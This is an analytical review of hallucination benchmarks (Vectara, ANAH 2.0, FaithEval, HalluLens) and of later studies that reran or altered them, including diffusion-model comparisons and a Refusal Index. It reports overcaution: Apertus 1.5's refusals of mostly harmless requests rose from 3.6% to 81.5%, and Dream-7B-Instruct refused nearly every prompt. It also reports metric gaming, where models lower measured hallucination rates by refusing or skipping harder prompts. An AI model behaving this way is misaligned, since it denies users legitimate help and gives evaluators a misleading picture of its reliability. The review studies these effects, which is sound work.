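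Vectara replaced the articles in late 2025 because the leading models had similar scores. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and the set includes material such as a reference manual for an electronic device. Hallucination rates rose sharply: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%. The software vendor CodingFleet (2026) reproduces a snapshot from May 2026 that lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. These figures cannot be compared with those from 2024 because the new articles are much harder.

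Models can also lower their hallucination rate on this leaderboard by refusing, because the prompt lets them reply that they are unable to summarise the text and Vectara leaves such replies out of the rate. Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its top-25 chart at the launch included only models that had answered at least 95% of the time. Outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation exactly. DEV.co, another vendor, points out that Vectara keeps the articles private and that the open version of the classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, may behave differently from the HHEM-2.3 now in use.

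ANAH 2.0, published by Yuzhe Gu and colleagues in 2024, gives the model a question with one or more accurate reference documents, from sources such as Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Encyclopaedia Britannica. A specially trained model labels each sentence of the answer as free of hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable, and the score is the percentage of sentences in the last two categories. Bang and colleagues quote results in which Qwen1.5-14B did best, at 5.33%, and LLaMA-7B worst, at 58.16%. They attribute LLaMA-7B's score mainly to differences between languages, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles a document in English.

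These rates count sentences, so they are not comparable with Vectara's, which count whole summaries. If 5.33% of sentences contained a hallucination and errors were independent, about 24% of five-sentence answers would contain at least one. ANAH 2.0 is a fixed test, and Bang and colleagues rate its resistance to data leakage as low. Its documents are accurate and come from sources that developers commonly train on, so a model could ignore the document, answer from memory and still score well.

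FaithEval, by Yifei Ming and colleagues, also from 2024, makes it harder to stay faithful to the supplied text. It has about 4,900 problems with three kinds of context. In the unanswerable kind, the text does not contain the answer. In the inconsistent kind, different documents support different answers. In the counterfactual kind, the text contradicts common sense or world knowledge, but the model should still follow it, as in HalluLens's example of the Olympics on Mars. A program marks a reply as correct if it contains the expected phrase. For replies such as "unknown", a looser setting also accepts other wordings.

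Models often fell back on common knowledge when the context was counterfactual, and answered with undue confidence when it held no answer. The preprint reports that performance fell by 13.6% to 68.4% as a result, depending on the model, and that newer models were not necessarily more faithful. Phrase-matching needs no judge, but it is crude, because a reply that contains the right phrase passes even if the model adds invented claims. However, a model can also pass if it reports the document's answer, Mars, and warns that the document is wrong, which is probably what most users would want.

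### Why the intrinsic tests stay fixed

HalluLens introduces new questions for its extrinsic tests but not for its intrinsic ones. In the preprint, Bang and colleagues give two reasons. A language model used as a judge could itself produce intrinsic hallucinations, and intrinsic tests need reference answers from human annotators. The published version gives only the second reason.

Both reasons are hard to reconcile with the rest of the benchmark. The LongWiki judge does the same job a judge of intrinsic hallucination would, and Bang and colleagues accepted it although nearly a quarter of the verdicts that people checked were wrong. In PreciseWikiQA, a model rather than a human annotator writes the reference answers. Two of the three adopted tests also use a model as the grader, though a specially trained one.

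A better argument for their caution is that judging errors matter more when hallucinations are rare. If 1.5% of summaries contain a hallucination and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, the measured rate triples to about 4.5%. The same judge would raise a rate of 50% only to 51.5%. This argument applies to easy summaries but is much weaker for counterfactual questions, where models fail often and a program can check for a phrase. A developer could take a new Wikipedia passage, change a name or a date, and ask a model what the passage says. Bang and colleagues call new intrinsic tests of this kind a promising direction for research.

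### The missing comparison

Bang and colleagues ran their 13 models only on the extrinsic tests, and the released code covers only those tests. For the intrinsic tests, the preprint quotes results that others had obtained, mostly for different models, and the published version omits them. The paper therefore can't show whether models that invent facts from memory also tend to misreport a document they are given.

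Four models appear in both the extrinsic results and the Vectara figures that the preprint quotes. The table gives their rates in percent, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Hallucinated summaries, December 2024 | Unsupported claims, LongWiki | Hallucinated when not refused, PreciseWikiQA | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 29.0 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.9 | 43.1 | 26.8 | 6.9 |
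| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 13.2 |

The summarisation test ranks the four models in the same order as LongWiki, but a different model comes first on PreciseWikiQA. GPT-4o was the most faithful summariser of the four, yet it accepted the most invented names. Perhaps faithfulness to a text is related to accuracy in long answers and has little to do with knowing when to refuse. But two of the summarisation rates differ by only 0.1 points, and four models could easily produce this pattern by chance. Running all 13 models through the open version of Vectara's classifier would have given much stronger evidence.

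## How other researchers have used and altered the benchmark

Bang and colleagues released code for only the three extrinsic tests, mostly under a CC-BY-NC licence, which rules out commercial use. Users must arrange their own access to the models. The example command in the instructions splits Llama-3.1-405B across eight GPUs. GeneratedEntities also requires access keys for Brave and OpenAI.

Bang and colleagues recommend using the same models to write questions and judge answers when replicating their results. Four later studies each changed some part of the benchmark or how it was run. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, generated 2,000 PreciseWikiQA questions instead of 5,000. *Lost in Diffusion*, which tests a newer type of language model, uses Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of Llama and leaves out GeneratedEntities. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026),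 in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, ran all three tests on Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

In the fourth study, Agnimo and colleagues looked for signs that a model is about to hallucinate. They used a compressed Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, even for the LongWiki claims that the original code assigns to the 405B model. Grading LongWiki answers from two models still took 31 GPU-hours, though with about 2,000 answers per model instead of the usual 250.

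### Why the scores don't compare

Xu and colleagues report hallucinations as a share of all PreciseWikiQA questions, while the original measure is a share of attempted questions. For Apertus 1.5 70B they give 59.6% hallucinated, 23.3% correct and 17.1% refused. The model therefore attempted 82.9% of the questions and hallucinated on 59.6 / 82.9, or about 72%, of those. The last column of the table gives the rate converted in the same way for the other Apertus models. All figures in the table are percentages.

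| Model | Refused | Correct | Hallucinated, of all questions | Hallucinated when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 9.4 | 18.8 | 71.9 | 79 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 13.3 | 15.2 | 71.5 | 82 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 18.7 | 27.4 | 54.0 | 66 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17.1 | 23.3 | 59.6 | 72 |

The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to have improved. Between versions, the 8B model's hallucination rate fell very slightly as a share of all questions but rose as a share of attempts. The choice also affects comparisons with older models. Llama-3.3-70B hallucinated on 50.2% of its attempts in the original results, which looks only nine points better than Apertus's 59.6%, but the two figures use different measures. On the same measure, the gap is about 22 points.

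Xu and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with the original ones for a different reason, the change of judge. They say the original judge was Llama-3.1-405B, but PreciseWikiQA used the 70B model. When they regraded the answers with Llama-3.3-70B, the rates moved by at most two points, so the choice of denominator affects the rates here much more than the choice of judge.

Bang and colleagues and *Lost in Diffusion* both tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which allows a further check. *Lost in Diffusion* used a different question-writer, judge and sample of invented names.

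| Measure, in percent | Original set-up | With Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, PreciseWikiQA | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| Hallucinated when not refused | 85.2 | 86.9 |
| Correct, of all questions | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| False acceptance, recombined names | 64.5 | 79.6 |

The PreciseWikiQA hallucination rate hardly changed even though a different company's model wrote and graded every question, which is reassuring. The false acceptance rate rose by 15 points, far more than chance would explain with 2,000 names. Gemini may be a stricter judge, or the new names may be harder, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

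For LongWiki, the choice of judge affects the scores more than their order. When Agnimo and colleagues regraded the answers with a Qwen model, it found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers similarly. In *Lost in Diffusion*, annotators agreed with Gemini on 84.3% of LongWiki claims, compared with 76.8% for the original judge. But the annotators checked each claim against the passages the code had retrieved, so their figure leaves out errors caused by failing to find the right passage.

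Agnimo and colleagues also noticed the contradictory instructions in the PreciseWikiQA judge prompt. They accepted either style of verdict. Llama answered "No" only twice in 6,000 judgements, so the mistake seems to have done little harm, at least with this judge. It also answered "Unverifiable" only twice.

### Diffusion models hallucinate more

Comparisons within one study are safer because every model is tested with the same questions and judge. *Lost in Diffusion* uses HalluLens to make such a comparison between ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models, which start from a masked passage and fill it in over many steps. A diffusion model can use words on both sides of a gap, so it might in principle make fewer mistakes.

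The main comparison uses two pairs of models. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, resembles LLaMA-3-8B in size and architecture. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are more closely matched because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. All four are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Type | Hallucinated when not refused | Correct, of all questions | LongWiki precision | False acceptance |
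|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Ordinary | 85.9 | 10.3 | 40.8 | 73.4 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 89.1 | 9.1 | 37.6 | 94.1 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 98.5 |

The diffusion model did worse on all four measures in both pairs. The smaller gap between Dream and Qwen is better evidence of the effect of diffusion, because LLaDA and LLaMA were trained on different data. But Dream was also trained further after being initialized with Qwen's weights, and may have lost some knowledge in the process. The false acceptance rates are less informative, because a base model is trained only to continue text and is unlikely to refuse anything.

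According to the paper, the gap exists partly because these models cannot revise a token once they have filled it in. LLaDA, which mostly fills in text from left to right, had a LongWiki F1 that stayed near 27% as the number of steps rose from 128 to 1,024. Dream, which fills in text in a freer order, improved with each increase.

Some of the failures are barely hallucinations in the ordinary sense, but HalluLens counts them the same as confident inventions. Annotators labelled 200 faulty outputs from LLaDA and Dream. In 60% of LLaDA's, the text broke down into fragments or empty symbols, and in 58% of Dream's, the model switched to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial.

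### Refusing without knowing

The instruction-trained diffusion models gave mixed results, largely because their refusal rates differed so much. Dream-7B-Instruct had a LongWiki precision of 95%, but it refused or left blank nearly every prompt, and its remaining answers contained only 23 claims, compared with 13,281 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Dream's F1 was 12% because F1 also accounts for recall.

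Dream also accepted fewer invented names than Qwen, 48% against 80%, but often because it declined to discuss medicines at all, as Gemma did in the original results. Another diffusion model, LLaDA2.0-mini, accepted 39%, about half the rate of the ordinary model it came from. Nearly half of its 1,215 refusals began "As of now, there is no". *Lost in Diffusion* leaves open whether the model recognized the invented names or had learned a habit of refusing.

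Apertus shows a similar split. Version 1.5 is much better than version 1.0 at refusing questions about things that don't exist, but not at refusing questions about real facts that it can't answer correctly. The 8B model's refusals rose from 27% to 87% on wholly invented names and from 18.5% to 38.2% on recombined ones, and the 70B model also improved on both. On PreciseWikiQA, which asks about real facts, the 8B model refused only four percentage points more often and the 70B model slightly less often, and both gave fewer correct answers.

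General caution is unlikely to explain all of this, since it should have raised refusals on PreciseWikiQA too. But Apertus 1.5 became more cautious in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that the 8B model's refusals of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training. Its LongWiki precision also rose, from 25.5% in version 1.0 to 33.2%, but its refusals rose from 2% to 27% of prompts, and some of the gain may come from skipping the harder ones.

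Pan and colleagues propose a direct measure of whether a model refuses the questions it would otherwise get wrong. They count HalluLens's metrics among those that combine refusals with correct answers, and object that such metrics change when a prompt merely tells the model to be more cautious. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse harder questions, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

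Measuring those probabilities directly would mean asking each question many times, so they estimate the correlation from two passes. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, a new prompt makes it answer the questions it refused. This shows how many of the refused questions it would have got wrong. They then assume that a hidden, normally distributed score lies behind refusal and another behind error, with a correlation ρ between them, and find the ρ that best fits the counts. The index is

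Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and would have got 30 of those 40 wrong. It answers the other 60 and gets 20 wrong. If refusal were unrelated to error, the model would have got only about 20 of the refused questions wrong. The best-fitting ρ is about 0.61, which gives an index of about 0.59.

On PreciseWikiQA, five models averaged 0.48, from 0.36 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-72B, so their refusals were informative but far from perfect. On the FaithEval tests, the average was 0.56 for counterfactual documents, 0.32 when the document contained no answer and 0.24 when documents disagreed. The last two tests have no correct answers to use in the second pass, so Pan and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of PreciseWikiQA questions, which would also be necessary for NonExistentRefusal.

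The objection to combined metrics applies only partly to HalluLens, which reports its three rates separately. But its main rate, the hallucination rate, depends on how cautious a model is. Across four prompts that encouraged more or less refusal, the share of attempts answered correctly (one minus the hallucination rate) had a standard deviation equal to 19% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index.

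The index is less useful for ranking models. Its rankings agreed less well across eight test settings than rankings based on the share of attempts answered correctly (0.47 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). The index did better only after Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. It is a useful addition to the HalluLens rates, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong.

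### Warning signs differ between tests

If a model's uncertainty reliably predicted hallucination, developers could use it to decide when the model should refuse. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of measuring uncertainty on the three HalluLens tests and on RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked the parts of answers that a supplied document doesn't support. One of the simplest measures adds up the negative log probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so an answer to which the model assigned a low probability gets a high score. Others measure how closely ten of the model's answers to the same question agree.

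The study scores each measure by the chance that it gives a bad answer a higher uncertainty than a good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On PreciseWikiQA, all six families of measures beat 0.5 on average, but on RAGTruth they were much closer to 0.5. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, answer length alone scored 0.75, higher than any uncertainty measure. A measure that did well on one test often did badly on another. For the same model, the rank correlation between tests averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, whereas between models on the same test it was 0.66 for PreciseWikiQA and 0.71 for LongWiki.

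The low correlations are averages over all pairs of tests, including pairs of extrinsic ones. They are therefore better evidence for reporting each test separately than for the HalluLens distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination.

The LongWiki result also depends on an odd definition of error. Agnimo and colleagues count an answer as bad if its F1 is below 50%. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has an F1 of 47.6%, so it counts as an error even though it contains no hallucination. Another limitation is that all three models are small and old. Llama-2-7B treated 1,928 of 2,000 invented names as real, which leaves only 72 good answers to compare with the bad ones.

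### How others describe the definitions

*Lost in Diffusion* adopts the HalluLens definition of hallucination, and Agnimo and colleagues adopt a softened version of it. The other two studies use the tests without distinguishing hallucination from factuality. Pan and colleagues call PreciseWikiQA a test of extrinsic hallucination but discuss HalluLens as one of many factuality evaluations. Xu and colleagues discuss their PreciseWikiQA results under the heading "Factual Reliability". The distinction makes little practical difference for Wikipedia facts that don't change.

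Xu and colleagues report only the standard scores for Apertus. The model would also be unusually good for testing the benchmark's definition of hallucination, because its developers use only openly available training data and list the datasets. A researcher could search those datasets for the claims that the judge marked as hallucinations and count how many have support outside Wikipedia.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes HalluLens least accurately, saying it has factual, ethical, logical, temporal and task-specific categories, and labels for the severity of each example. HalluLens has none of these, and its extrinsic tests have no fixed set of examples to label. The categories closely match headings in the survey's classification, so its author may have confused that classification with HalluLens. The survey also defines extrinsic hallucination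 as inconsistency with "training data or reality". Unlike HalluLens's definition, this would make the outdated answer about the Tokyo Olympics a hallucination.
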